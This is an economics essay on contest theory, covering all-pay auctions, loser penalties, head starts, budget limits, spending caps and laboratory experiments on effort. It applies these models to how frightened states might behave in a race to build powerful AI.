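In a race, the losers can't recover their effort. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) studies such contests, known as all-pay auctions, when the losers care who wins. In one of its examples, scaled here so that each contestant values its own victory at 100, two contestants are at opposite extremes and one is in the centre. The centrist values a victory for either extreme at 50. Each extreme values the centrist's victory at 50 and the other extreme's at 25.

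Each of the two extremes would exert an effort of up to 75 to beat the other, and exerts 37.5 on average. The centrist stays out, even though this lets one of them win. With an effort of 60, it would beat both rivals 64 percent of the time. Preventing an extreme's victory is worth 50 to it, so its average gain would be 32, which is less than the effort of 60. Adding more centrists changes nothing, since they all stay out.

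Under the lottery rule, the centrist does compete, with an effort of 8, and wins 20 percent of the time. Total effort is 40, compared with 75 in the all-pay auction. Whether taking part is worthwhile for a moderate state may therefore depend on how much luck the race involves.

The economist Ron Siegel had shown that contestants' expected payoffs in ordinary all-pay auctions are generally the same in every equilibrium. Klose and Kovenock (2014), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities*, find that this result no longer holds when losers care who wins. Different equilibria can give different payoffs, and identical contestants can have different payoffs in the same equilibrium. The usual equilibrium, with only two active contestants, still exists if the differences in harm are small.

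In another example from their 2012 paper, two friendly states face a hostile one. Each state values its own victory at 100 and a victory for the other side at zero, and the friends value each other's victory at 50. In one equilibrium, one friend stays out while the other fights the hostile state on equal terms. The friend that stays out has an expected payoff of 25, and the one that fights has an expected payoff of zero. In another equilibrium, each friend stays out about 40 percent of the time, and all three states have an expected payoff of about 16. The hostile state wins half the time in both equilibria.

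### Leaving the resistance to a stronger state

Each friend would like the other to do the fighting. Klose and Kovenock cite a result by Baik and colleagues that all-pay auctions between groups have an equilibrium in which only the member of each group who values victory most makes any effort. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the same temptation for two firms that have no use for an invention but want to keep it from a third. Each would rather the other paid for it.

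In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model of a sale, an agreement to share the cost can be stable only if one buyer's value is very large compared with the harms. Otherwise, some group of participants can always do better by breaking away from any agreement, even one with side payments.

Boosey and Brown find in *Network Contest Games* that, in lottery contests, contestants who would suffer from many rivals' victories compete hardest, while those who would benefit from many rivals' victories may invest nothing. A threatened state with a powerful friend is in both positions, because it fears one rival's victory but could accept its friend's.

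A simple test shows which of these is stronger in a lottery contest. Suppose a protector and a hostile state are already competing, and the threatened state wants to win only to escape harm. Let *T* be the total effort of the other two and *H* the harm the threatened state expects if it stays out. A first small unit of effort gives it about a 1/*T* chance of winning, which reduces the expected harm by about *H*/*T*. The state should therefore join only if *H* is greater than *T*.

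If the protector and the hostile state each have a stake of 100, their total effort is 50 and each wins half the time. Suppose the threatened state would lose 10 if the protector won. It joins only if it would lose more than 90 from a victory by the hostile state. If the protector's stake rises to 300, total effort rises to 75 and the protector wins three-quarters of the time. The threatened state then joins only if it would lose more than 270 from a victory by the hostile state.

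So a state that fears subjugation may still leave the race to a strong protector it trusts, just as some states have relied on an ally's nuclear weapons. If the protector's victory would hurt it as much as the hostile state's, the thresholds fall from 90 to 50 and from 270 to 75.

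## Penalties that depend on how far behind the loser finishes

In the examples so far, the penalty for losing is the same whether a contestant nearly won or never tried. In many real contests, it depends on how far behind the loser finishes. A company that comes second in a market may still sell enough to survive, and a state with the weaker army may still be able to inflict enough losses to make an invasion not worthwhile. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States, but its bomb could still deter an attack.

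A loser penalty is graded if it shrinks as the loser finishes closer to the winner, or disappears once the loser passes some threshold. A graded penalty can give a contestant who has no chance of coming first good reason to work hard. The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named paper.

### A laggard that cannot win but still invests

Suppose the leader in a technology race has reached a level of 100 and stays there. Each unit of progress costs the laggard 1. The laggard values first place at 40 and faces a penalty of 60 for losing, so its stake is 100. Overtaking the leader would cost slightly more than 100, so if the penalty is the same however far behind the laggard finishes, the laggard does best to spend nothing and accept a payoff of −60.

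Now suppose a level of 30 removes the penalty, perhaps because a state at that level can deter an attack. The laggard still has no chance of winning, but it invests 30 to avoid a loss of 60 and ends up with −30.

The laggard also stops at 30. Beyond that level it can gain only the 40 from first place, which would take more than another 70 units of effort. Someone who saw it invest heavily and then stop might think it had become discouraged, when it had stopped because it had what it needed.

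The threshold also makes the leader safer. Under the all-or-nothing penalty, the laggard would overtake any leader below 100, but with the threshold it can get a payoff of −30 by stopping at 30, so it overtakes only a leader below 70.

The result is the same under the lottery rule. Against a leader whose effort is 100, the laggard exerts no effort if the penalty is all or nothing and 30 units if there is a threshold. With an effort of 30, it wins 23 percent of the time, but one more unit would add only 0.24 to its expected winnings.

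### When the leader can respond

The leader's level was fixed in that example. Suppose instead that both sides choose their levels at the same time in an all-pay auction, and that winning is worth 100 to the leader. The laggard then invests 30 in six cases out of ten, and otherwise picks a level at random between 30 and 70. The leader always picks at random from that range. Both sides behave as they would in the original contest with prize values of 100 and 40, except that each investment is 30 higher. The laggard is still discouraged from trying to win, but its lowest investment is now the threshold instead of zero.

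| Penalty on the laggard | Leader's average effort | Laggard's average effort | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| 60, all or nothing | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | −60 |
| 60, removed at level 30 | 50 | 38 | 20% | 30 | −30 |
| 60, removed at level 50 | 70 | 58 | 20% | 10 | −50 |

Both sides are better off with either threshold than with the all-or-nothing penalty, but a threshold does not always reduce total effort. Replacing the all-or-nothing penalty with a threshold of 50 raises total effort from 100 to 128, because the leader has to beat a laggard that never stops below 50.

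### Penalties that shrink gradually

With a graded penalty, extra effort can reduce the penalty as well as raise the chance of winning. The reduction matters only if the contestant loses. But when a contestant is very unlikely to win and more effort barely changes that, almost all of the return on effort comes from reducing the penalty.

A smooth penalty spreads that return over many units of effort. If the penalty of 60 fell by 0.6 for each unit of progress towards a leader at 100, the laggard would make no effort, because each unit costs 1 and would save only 0.6. With the threshold at 30, the laggard avoids the whole penalty with 30 units of effort, saving 2 per unit, though the first 29 units alone don't reduce the penalty.

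A smooth penalty produces some effort if the first steps forward reduce it most. Suppose the penalty is 60 when the gap is 100 and is proportional to the square of the gap. The first unit of progress then reduces the penalty by about 1.2. Each further unit reduces it by less, and the laggard stops after about 17 units, when another would reduce it by only 1.

If the laggard doesn't know where the threshold is, the threshold works like a smooth penalty. Suppose the laggard knows only that it lies between 10 and 50, with every level equally likely. Each unit of effort in that range is worth 1.5, so the laggard raises its effort to 50. If the range ran from 0 to 80, each unit would be worth only 0.75 and the laggard would make no effort, even though it would match a threshold known to be at 40. Uncertainty can therefore lead a frightened state to build more than it needs or to give up.

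Some experimental evidence suggests that graded outcomes encourage weaker contestants. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared a single prize with one divided among contestants in proportion to their achievement. Dividing the prize attracted more entrants and raised total achievement, mainly because it discouraged weaker entrants less, while stronger ones performed the same under both schemes. The same economists found in *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* that effort was highest when the best performer took everything, so graded rewards may help mostly by getting weaker people to enter. These experiments divided a prize rather than imposing a penalty.

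### Telling a secure laggard from a discouraged one

Predicting what a laggard will do requires knowing what it is trying to secure. The table shows the laggard's best effort against leaders at three fixed levels. The laggard always values first place at 40, and its penalty is 60 except in the third row, where the penalty varies with how far behind it finishes.

| What reduces the penalty | Leader at 80 | Leader at 100 | Leader at 120 |
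|---|---|---|---|
| Only winning | just over 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching level 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Narrowing the gap (the squared penalty above) | 0 | 17 | 37 |
| Getting within 70 of the leader | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Only the first row shows the usual discouragement effect. In the second row, the leader's progress makes no difference to the laggard. In the last two, a bigger lead makes the laggard work harder, because it has to keep up with the leader to limit its loss. Deterrence may work this way if a state's weapons have to get past its rival's defences, which can improve. But the laggard would quit if the lead were too big. Against a leader at 140, for example, a laggard that had to get within 70 would need to spend 70 to avoid losing 60.

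A laggard that spends nothing against a leader at 80 may therefore respond most strongly when the leader moves ahead. Its current budget would not show this. It's also unclear whether AI has a level that makes second place safe.

### Trying not to come last

With three or more contestants, a contestant may need to finish ahead of only one other to avoid the penalty. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, study contests in which each contestant's output is its effort plus a random amount of skill, and stronger contestants tend to draw more skill. Stronger contestants work harder than weaker ones when only first place wins a prize, but weaker contestants work harder when everyone except the last gets the same prize.

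In one example with three contestants, the strongest makes 38 percent more effort than the weakest when the winner takes everything. When only the contestant who finishes last misses out, the weakest makes 74 percent more effort than the strongest. A strong contestant is probably already safe from finishing last, so extra effort does little for it. With four contestants and two equal prizes, the third strongest works hardest.

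The result depends on what strength means. Giebe and Gürtler note that stronger contestants consistently exert more effort in models where strength means a lower cost of effort or a higher value of winning. Their own definition fits a state that starts with more industry or expertise and would outperform its rivals at equal effort.

### When effort changes what losing costs

Thresholds and gaps are cases of what economists call spillovers, in which a contestant's effort changes both who wins and what winning or losing is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, solve a large family of contests between two equal sides. The winner gets a prize minus multiples of its own effort and its rival's. The loser incurs a fixed penalty plus multiples of the two efforts, which can differ from the winner's multiples. Any of these multiples can be negative, as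 when one firm's research helps the other.

In one of their examples, the loser's penalty grows the further behind it finishes. The table shows what their formulas give for this and other cases in an all-pay auction with a prize of 100.

| What happens to the loser, besides paying for its own effort | Average effort of each side | Expected payoff of each side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Loses 0.5 for each unit by which the winner beat it | 77 | −39 |
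| Loses 1 for each unit of the winner's effort | 72 | −72 |
| Pays half of the winner's costs | 100 | −50 |
| Gains 0.5 for each unit of the winner's effort | 43 | 21 |

The penalty in the second row averages 23 and raises each side's average effort by 27. A fixed penalty of 23 would raise it by about 11. The graded penalty has a larger effect because each unit of effort a loser spends reduces its penalty by half a unit. Baye and colleagues assume that this reduction is always less than one unit. If it were more, even a side that was certain to lose would gain by working harder.

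The fourth row resembles a war indemnity, which a defeated state pays towards the victor's costs. *Optimal Reimbursement Schemes in Contests* (Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds that both sides take part in a lottery contest only if the loser repays less than the full cost. The last row could describe a follower that copies some of the leader's work. Copying makes coming second less bad, so both sides try less.

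### When the side with higher costs does better

Baye and colleagues consider only equal contestants. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, let the two sides differ and let both sides' efforts affect the value of winning. They assume that a higher level always costs more, which rules out the threshold at 30, where going from 29 to 30 leaves a loser better off.

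In one application, an attacker and a defender fight over territory that the attacker's effort damages. Both sides value the territory equally and have the same cost of effort. If the damage from each unit of the attacker's effort equals the cost of that effort, the attacker wins only 31 percent of the time. The attacker destroys part of what it hopes to win, so it has less reason to fight hard.

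Betto and Thomas also show that spillovers can reverse the usual result, giving the contestant with higher costs a positive expected payoff and the other zero. In their example, both contestants value the prize in the same way, but reaching a level *s* costs the first *s*² and the second *s*. Levels stay below 0.9, so the first contestant has lower costs. Without spillovers, the prize is worth 0.9 to each, and the first contestant has the positive expected payoff.

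They then suppose that each side's effort lowers the value of the prize to the other, most sharply around a level of 0.5. If this effect is strong enough, the second contestant gets a positive payoff and the first gets zero. This is because the second contestant has a lower marginal cost above 0.5, although its total cost is higher. It therefore chooses high levels more often, which makes the prize worth much less to the first.

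When both sides value the prize in the same way, the side with higher costs can come out ahead only if effort by one side lowers the prize's value to the other, at least over some range. If each extra unit of effort also costs that side more at every level, several further conditions apply. For example, at least at some levels, an extra unit of its own effort must raise the prize's value to it by more than the difference between the two sides' costs for that unit. Its costs also cannot be a fixed multiple of its rival's. A laggard whose costs are 2.5 times the leader's for every unit of progress, like the one in the first example of a cost disadvantage, therefore could not come out ahead this way.

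## Costs, budgets and head starts that a high stake cannot overcome

A government that fears defeat may be willing to pay almost anything to avoid it and still be unable to catch up, because it starts too far behind, pays much more than the leader for the same progress, or runs out of money. A large enough penalty for losing can make up for a late start or high costs, but not for a shortage of money.

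The calculations in this section are the author's own, from standard results, except where a named paper is the source.

### How far a laggard can go

A contestant's reach is the highest level of performance that it could pay for and would still find worthwhile if winning were certain. Suppose each unit of performance costs *c* and the contestant has a budget of *B*. It will not spend more than its stake, *V* + *L*, and it cannot spend more than *B*, so

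reach = min(*V* + *L*, *B*)/*c*,

where min means the smaller of the two. A laggard with a stake of 100, a budget of 60 and a cost of 2 per unit has a reach of 30. As before, the penalty counts only if it is unavoidable.

Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, uses reach to calculate each contestant's expected gain from an all-pay contest, even when contestants differ in their costs and starting positions. With one prize, only the contestant with the longest reach can expect to do better than by making no effort. Its expected gain is what it would have left after winning at the second-longest reach. In the first example, this was 100 − 40, or 60. Siegel proved the rule for all but borderline cases, such as two contestants tied for the second-longest reach.

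In Siegel's model, contestants can spend as much as they like. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, add spending limits and find that Siegel's method still works once the limits are included in the calculation of reach.

### When a head start ends the contest

Suppose the leader begins at a level *h*, perhaps because it already has better technology. The laggard has to get above *h* to have any chance of winning an all-pay auction, which costs slightly more than *c* × *h*. It therefore gives up if

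*h* ≥ min(*V* + *L*, *B*)/*c*.

The table applies this to a laggard that values winning at 40 and faces a head start of 50.

| Cost per unit | Budget | Cost of matching the head start | Penalty that brings the laggard back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 50 | Anything above 10 |
| 4 | No limit | 200 | Anything above 160 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | None is large enough |

If the laggard gives up, the leader has no reason to spend anything either. Siegel gives an example in which one firm's head start is so large that it is certain to win and nobody invests, although the prize is valuable. Unequal prize values alone can't produce this result in an all-pay auction, because the laggard would compete if it expected the leader to spend nothing. So in this model, a large lead in AI can end the spending, as people hope, only if the leader has a head start.

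If the penalty is just above 10, the laggard competes only occasionally. In the next table, the leader values winning at 100 and faces no penalty, each unit costs each side 1, and neither side has a spending limit.

| Penalty on the laggard | Laggard stays out | Laggard's average effort | Leader's average effort | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | Always | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
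| 20 | 90% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 9% | 90 |
| 60 | 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 38% | 50 |
| 100 | 10% | 85.5 | 28.9 | 61% | 10 |

With a penalty of 60 and no head start, each side would spend 50 on average. The head start cuts the leader's spending much more than the laggard's, so the laggard spends three times as much as the leader and still usually loses. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, likewise finds that whenever contestants value winning equally, those with larger head starts win more often and spend less. When contestants differ only in how much they value winning, those who value it more spend more. A leader that spends less than its rival may therefore be doing so only because it has a head start.

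Siegel also looks at three contestants competing for two prizes. This resembles a race among three states in which only the last would be dominated. If the middle state has only a small head start, the weakest sometimes aims just high enough to compete with the middle state for second place, and sometimes competes with both rivals at a higher level. If the middle state's head start is large, the weakest either stays out or competes at the top level.

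### A frightened laggard with little money

A tight budget can hurt a laggard even when the leader has no head start. Suppose the laggard can spend at most 45, the leader has no limit, and the leader wins ties.

| Penalty on the laggard | Laggard's stake | Laggard's average effort | Leader's average effort | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 45 | 10.1 | 22.5 | 22.5% |
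| 60 | 100 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 10% |
| 460 | 500 | 10.1 | 43 | 2% |

Once the stake exceeds the budget, a larger penalty makes the laggard less likely to win and no longer makes it work harder. The leader can guarantee victory by spending 45, and it does so more often when the laggard has more to lose. If it didn't, the laggard would find it worthwhile to spend its whole budget every time, and the leader would then do better by always spending 45.

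Limits on both sides, by contrast, can make the contest even. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study two lobbyists who face the same spending cap. They prove that if the cap is below half of what winning is worth to the weaker lobbyist, both spend up to the cap and each wins half the time. If winning is worth 100 to one lobbyist and 40 to the other, a cap of 18 raises total spending from 28 to 36, because the stronger side can no longer outspend the weaker one. Caps between 14 and 20 raise the total, while lower ones reduce it. Che and Gale say their results also apply to contestants with limited funds, and that limits on research spending could speed up innovation.

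A penalty for losing can remove this side effect. If a penalty of 60 gives both sides a stake of 100, total spending without a cap is 100, and any cap below 50 reduces it. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* adds that if nobody yet knows what winning is worth to each side, a lower cap always reduces expected total spending. Governments negotiating a limit on AI spending would probably know little about each other's stakes, so this result may be more relevant to them.

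Applying the same spending cap to both sides looks less fair if one already has a head start. With a head start of 50 and a cap of 45 on new spending, the laggard can't catch up, so neither side spends anything. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) extends Che and Gale's model to a politician who already favours one lobbyist, and finds that a cap always helps the favoured lobbyist.

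Pastine and Pastine show that this can change if the side without the head start gets more from each unit of money. Suppose the leader starts at 50 and gains one unit of performance per unit spent, while the laggard starts at zero and gains two. With a spending cap of 60, the laggard could reach 120 and the leader 110, but with a cap of 40, the laggard could reach only 80 and the leader 90. A laggard with efficient researchers might therefore accept a moderate cap and reject a strict one.

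Che and Gale's *Expected Revenue of All-Pay Auctions and First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions with Budget Constraints* (1996) shows that budgets restrict bidders less often when everyone pays than when only the winner does. A severe penalty for losing counteracts this because it raises the amount contestants want to spend.

### When luck plays a larger part

Under the lottery rule, the laggard can win without overtaking the leader. As with the threatened state that has a protector, it gives up only if its first small unit of performance isn't worth the cost, which happens when *h* is at least (*V* + *L*)/*c*. With a head start of 50, the minimum penalties are the same as before, 10 when *c* is 1 and 160 when *c* is 4.

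The budget matters much less. With a penalty of 60 and a cost of 1, the laggard spends 20.7 and wins 29 percent of the time, so a budget of 45 doesn't restrict it. Even a budget of 10 would let it win 17 percent of the time. The leader adds nothing to its head start in either case.

The claim that a poor laggard must give up depends on the race being close to an all-pay auction. If a small research team could reach powerful AI first through a lucky idea, a limited budget would reduce a frightened state's chances without driving it out of the race.

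### Why an existential stake is not infinite

Even if a state facing subjugation or destruction had an infinite stake, its reach would still be only *B*/*c*, so a large enough lead could make it give up.

An infinite stake also conflicts with Siegel's assumption that every contestant would rather lose without trying than win at a high enough cost. Pastine and Pastine need this assumption only for contestants without a spending limit, so in their model a limited contestant's stake can be as large as one likes. Beyond a certain point, however, only the spending limit affects that contestant's reach.

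Infinite stakes also make it impossible to choose sensibly between plans. If defeat were infinitely bad, a plan with a 50 percent chance of defeat and one with a 99 percent chance would both have an expected payoff of minus infinity, so a government comparing expected payoffs would have no reason to prefer the first.

Governments also face other threats to their survival. Money spent on an AI race can't pay for soldiers or food imports, and a ruler who taxes people heavily to fund the race may be overthrown before it ends. Suppose losing the race would raise the chance of a state's collapse by 10 percentage points, and each unit spent on the race raises the chance of collapse from other causes by 0.25 points. The state should then spend at most 40 units to be sure of winning. This limit is the same however highly the state values survival, because losing the race and spending on it both put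 survival at risk.

The state won't necessarily give up. If each unit of spending raised the other risks by only 0.05 points, as it might for a rich and secure country, the limit would be 200. To tell which case applies, we'd need to know how much losing the race endangers the state compared with trying to win it, and calling the stake existential doesn't tell us that.

### Raising the budget and lowering the cost

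Fear can, however, increase a laggard's budget. People may accept taxes and shortages in an emergency that they would otherwise refuse. Suppose the laggard's budget is 45 in normal times but grows by 0.25 for each unit of the penalty it fears. Any penalty above 20 then lets it overcome a head start of 50. If the budget were fixed at 45, no penalty would be enough.

Borrowing has a similar effect because it turns the budget from a fixed limit into a point where costs rise. Suppose the laggard has 45 of its own money and each further unit costs it 2, including interest. Getting past a level of 50 then costs slightly more than 55, so a penalty above 15 is enough.

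Economists have argued about the same distinction in lobbying. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein objected to Che and Gale's result on the grounds that a cap has no effect on spending if both lobbyists have the same costs and can exceed it by paying an extra cost. In a 2006 reply, Che and Gale showed that such a cap can still raise total spending if the lobbyists' costs differ and the cap narrows that difference.

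Borrowing helps less if its cost rises steeply. For bidders facing such costs, Kang and Unwin (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits*, suggest a model in which the amount a loser forfeits grows exponentially with its bid. In the extreme case, bids depend on what bidders expect of their rivals and hardly at all on the prize's value.

Mobilising a little may also be pointless. Pastine and Pastine consider contestants who can invest to raise their own limits before an all-pay auction, for instance by building factories or increasing their credit. With one prize, a contestant would either invest enough to have the longest reach or not invest at all. In the example with a head start of 50, the leader would spend up to 100 more to win, so its reach is 150. A laggard that raised its budget from 45 to 60 could compete again, but on average it would be no better off than if it had conceded.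 A very rich company may not need to raise its budget, in which case its costs and the leader's head start matter more.

A laggard can also lower its costs by stealing or copying the leader's work, as Soviet spies did for the atomic bomb programme. If this cuts the cost per unit from 4 to 2, the penalty needed to overcome a head start of 50 falls from 160 to 60. Copying can also shorten the race. If a laggard with a cost of 4 could copy the first 30 units for free, it would pay for only the remaining 20. A penalty above 40 would then be enough, and the laggard would need a budget of just over 80 instead of 200.

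## What laboratory contests show about people who stand to lose

The equilibria assume that contestants weigh every cost and probability correctly. People in laboratory contests, who spend money supplied by the experimenter to win a prize, often behave differently. Some of these differences support the idea that fear of losing keeps a trailing contestant competing, and others are evidence against it. The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named work.

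### A larger prize and a wider gap

*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* reports a lottery contest among 192 students in Munich. In each round, a student had 600 points, worth one cent each, to spend on lottery tickets. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In half the sessions, everyone got one ticket per point. In the other half, one student in each pair got two tickets per point.

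The prize was worth the same to both students in a pair, so theory predicts that the weaker and the stronger student would each spend 11 percent less than evenly matched players. The table compares this prediction with average spending once students had some practice in their roles.

| | Prize of 200, predicted | Prize of 200, actual | Prize of 1,000, predicted | Prize of 1,000, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
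| Equal players | 50 | 60.3 | 250 | 260.3 |
| Weaker player | 44.4 | 54.0 | 222 | 191.2 |
| Stronger player | 44.4 | 58.7 | 222 | 259.0 |

The stronger students hardly eased off at either prize. The weaker ones spent 10 percent less than equal players when the prize was small and 27 percent less when it was large. (The smaller difference is statistically significant only after controlling for students' characteristics.)

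This is evidence against the claim that higher stakes always restore a weak contestant's effort. The weaker students spent more when the prize was five times as large, but they fell further behind. In the earlier example, an equal penalty brought the two contestants closer together because they had valued winning differently. Here the weaker students had less ability, which raising the stakes for both sides does not change. In theory, the gap should have stayed the same.

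The experiment varied a prize rather than a penalty. A student who bought no tickets kept all 600 points, so nobody had to compete to avoid a loss. The large prize also always came after the small one. With the large prize, spending by students in the weak role rose from 155 in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. The students swapped roles halfway, and the bolder half played the weak role second, so the rise may partly reflect who was playing rather than a recovery.

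A bigger gap in ability may discourage the stronger player too. The paper cites an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which stronger players kept up their effort when they had a twofold advantage but reduced it when they had a fourfold one.

### Competing to avoid last place

*Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing a penalty. The experiment put 216 students in Innsbruck into groups of three or six. Each student chose an effort level and paid for it, then a computer added a random number to each choice and ranked the totals. In one version the top student got a larger payment than the rest, in another the bottom student got a smaller one, and a third version had both. For each group size, total payments were the same in all three versions, and in theory every student should have chosen an effort of about 73.

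In practice, the contest with only a top prize produced the least effort. Penalising last place instead of rewarding first raised average effort by 7.8 in groups of three and 11.4 in groups of six. Using both the prize and the penalty raised it by 9.6 and 20.5, respectively.

The penalty worked mainly by stopping people from giving up. With only a top prize, many students in groups of six chose an effort of 10 or less, while many others chose more than 80. With only a bottom penalty, very few chose either extreme.

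This can be explained without fear of losing. In a group of six with one top prize, a student who slacks off gives up a modest chance of winning but saves the effort, so they lose little overall. If there is a penalty for coming last, slacking off also makes the penalty more likely, so the student loses more. Dutcher and colleagues show that a model in which people make a mistake less often when they lose more by it predicts that the top prize alone will do worst, but not that the combined scheme will do best. The students' loss aversion, which the experimenters measured separately, did not predict their effort.

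In groups of six with both a prize and a penalty, students who had just finished last raised their effort by 16 more than those who had finished in the middle. Finishing first made little difference. A state that loses a race to build powerful AI, however, may not get another round in which to try harder.

The students in this experiment were equally able and could not leave the contest. Thomas and Wang showed in theory that even a small punishment for last place can drive weak contestants out when they are free to leave.

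### What people count as a loss

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It can make people fight less hard in a contest, because the effort a loser has put in also counts as a loss.

Kong (2008), in *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, measured the loss aversion of 60 students in Nottingham by comparing the prices at which they would sell and buy a mug, a notebook and a box of chocolates. The selling price averaged 1.52 times the buying price among the more loss-averse half and 1.03 times among the rest. The students then played 30 rounds of a three-person lottery contest against others from the same half. The more loss-averse students spent less, as theory predicts, but both halves spent more than predicted. The difference between the halves shrank as the students gained experience.

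In *Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests*, Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2018) got a different result by changing what students felt they had to lose. In one version, two students started with nothing and competed for a prize. In another, each started with a prize and the loser had to give it up. The possible earnings were the same in both, but students bid significantly more when defending a prize. In a third version, one student tried to take a prize that the other already held. The differences involving that version went in the predicted directions but were not statistically significant.

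The two results are compatible if people measure outcomes from different starting points. The table shows the predicted effort of two equal players in a lottery contest with 100 at stake, when a loss counts twice as much as a gain.

| What counts double | Effort of each player |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 |
| The effort a loser has wasted | 20 |
| The prize a loser has to give up | 50 |
| Both, when winning only avoids a loss of 100 | 25 |

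In the last row, the two effects cancel. A state that races only to avoid domination may also regard its spending as a loss, in which case loss aversion adds nothing to the effect of the penalty. Loss aversion makes such a state race harder only if it feels the loss of independence more keenly than the loss of money.

### Expecting to lose

People may also compare the result with what they expected. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* uses this idea, called disappointment aversion, to explain why the weaker students in Munich held back while the stronger ones did not. Losing disappoints a favourite more than an underdog who did not expect to win, so disappointment works like a loser penalty that is larger for the favourite.

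Suppose the prize is 100, one player gets twice as many tickets for each unit of effort, and each unit by which the result falls short of expectations hurts as much as losing one more unit. If the favourite expects to win two times in three and the underdog one time in three, defeat feels like losing an extra 67 to the favourite and an extra 33 to the underdog. In equilibrium, the favourite then puts in 34 units of effort and the underdog 27, compared with 37.5 each for equal players who expect to win half the time. The underdog's effort falls by 27 percent, much as it did with the large prize in Munich, but the favourite's also falls, by 9 percent. With a twofold difference in ability, the favourite's effort can stay steady in this model only if the two players' expected chances of winning add up to more than one, which means at least one of them is overconfident.

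*Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, a theoretical paper, shows how expectations can keep people out of a contest. In its model, contestants dislike ending up with less than they might have won. If this dislike is strong enough, a small chance of winning is worse than none. At twice the level of loss aversion where this begins, a 10 percent chance of a prize of 100 brings an expected gain of 10 but an expected psychological loss of 18.

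According to the paper, an organiser who has a fixed budget and doesn't know contestants' costs should always give the same prize to everyone except the person who comes last. When loss aversion is strong, the organiser should make the penalty for last place milder. With three contestants and a budget of 100, the best prizes are 50, 50 and 0 when loss aversion is moderate, and about 47, 47 and 5 at the stronger level in the example. Even with the milder penalty, each contestant stays out 13 percent of the time, and the effort the organiser can count on is about a third lower than if nobody were loss-averse.

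Staying out brings a payoff of zero in that model, so the penalty is avoidable. The same feelings could also make a laggard concede when conceding brings the penalty. Suppose it loses 60 if it concedes or is defeated, gains 40 if it wins, and has a 10 percent chance of winning. In the simple model, competing is worth 10 more than conceding, before counting effort. With the psychological loss of 18, it is worth 8 less. A government that already takes defeat for granted might therefore give up, while one that still compares every outcome with its present independence would fight on.

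### Fighting to gain and fighting to keep

*Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments with a game that gives the two sides different motives. An attacker and a defender each start with, say, 10 units of money and secretly decide how much to spend. If the attacker spends more, it takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they didn't spend.

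The attacker can avoid any risk by spending nothing, but the defender has no such option and can lose everything without having provoked anyone. In equilibrium, the attacker stays out more than a third of the time, while the defender nearly always spends something. If the players can divide their money finely, average spending is 2.6 on attack and 3.7 on defence, and neither side spends more than about 6.3.

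Real players also spend less on attack than on defence, but more on both than the theory predicts, and they often spend more than 6. Attackers win about 30 percent of the time, in line with the prediction. The fighting destroys about 40 percent of the players' combined wealth.

These results support the distinction between the two kinds of penalty, but they don't show that fear gives defenders extra energy. Under these rules, even a player with no feelings about loss would spend more on defence. Spending on defence does seem to depend less on the player's state of mind than spending on attack does. People given the hormone oxytocin spent less on attack than people given a placebo, but no less on defence.

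Threats can make people more aggressive as well as more defensive. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, groups of three attacked or defended, and each member had 20 units to spend. Spending on attack rose when members' own money was at risk of destruction. Fear may explain this, or members may have had less to lose by spending money that might disappear anyway.

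*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes a game in which people could strike first to prevent an attack. When an attack would cost them half their money, 19 percent struck first. In two earlier studies, where an attack would cost two-thirds, 50 and 30 percent did. This fits the idea that a larger penalty makes people more willing to strike first, but the studies may have differed in other ways, and the paper calls for an experiment that varies the damage directly.

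### From students to states

Participants in these experiments have little to lose. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* ran the attacker-defender game in 51 countries, and a player's whole stake in a round was worth ten minutes of the average wage. In *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, participants received 80 yuan for turning up, regardless of how the game went. No ethical experiment can make people fear for their survival, so the size of the changes in effort seen in the laboratory is a poor guide to how much a frightened government would spend.

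The direction of an effect may be more reliable than its size, especially if it appears in different settings. De Dreu and colleagues report that groups, like individuals, spend less on attack than on defence and win about 30 percent of the time when attacking. Attacking groups find it harder to coordinate than defending groups because their members are more tempted to let others pay. A government trying to overtake a rival might face a similar problem with its ministries and companies, though these have contracts, laws and leaders, which the three-student groups in the laboratory lacked.

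De Dreu and colleagues also find success rates of about 30 percent in wars to overturn the status quo and in hostile takeovers of companies. The match with the laboratory rate is weak evidence that the game explains those cases, because many other processes could produce the same rate. Governments and companies also choose when to attack, whereas experimenters assign students the attacker's role.

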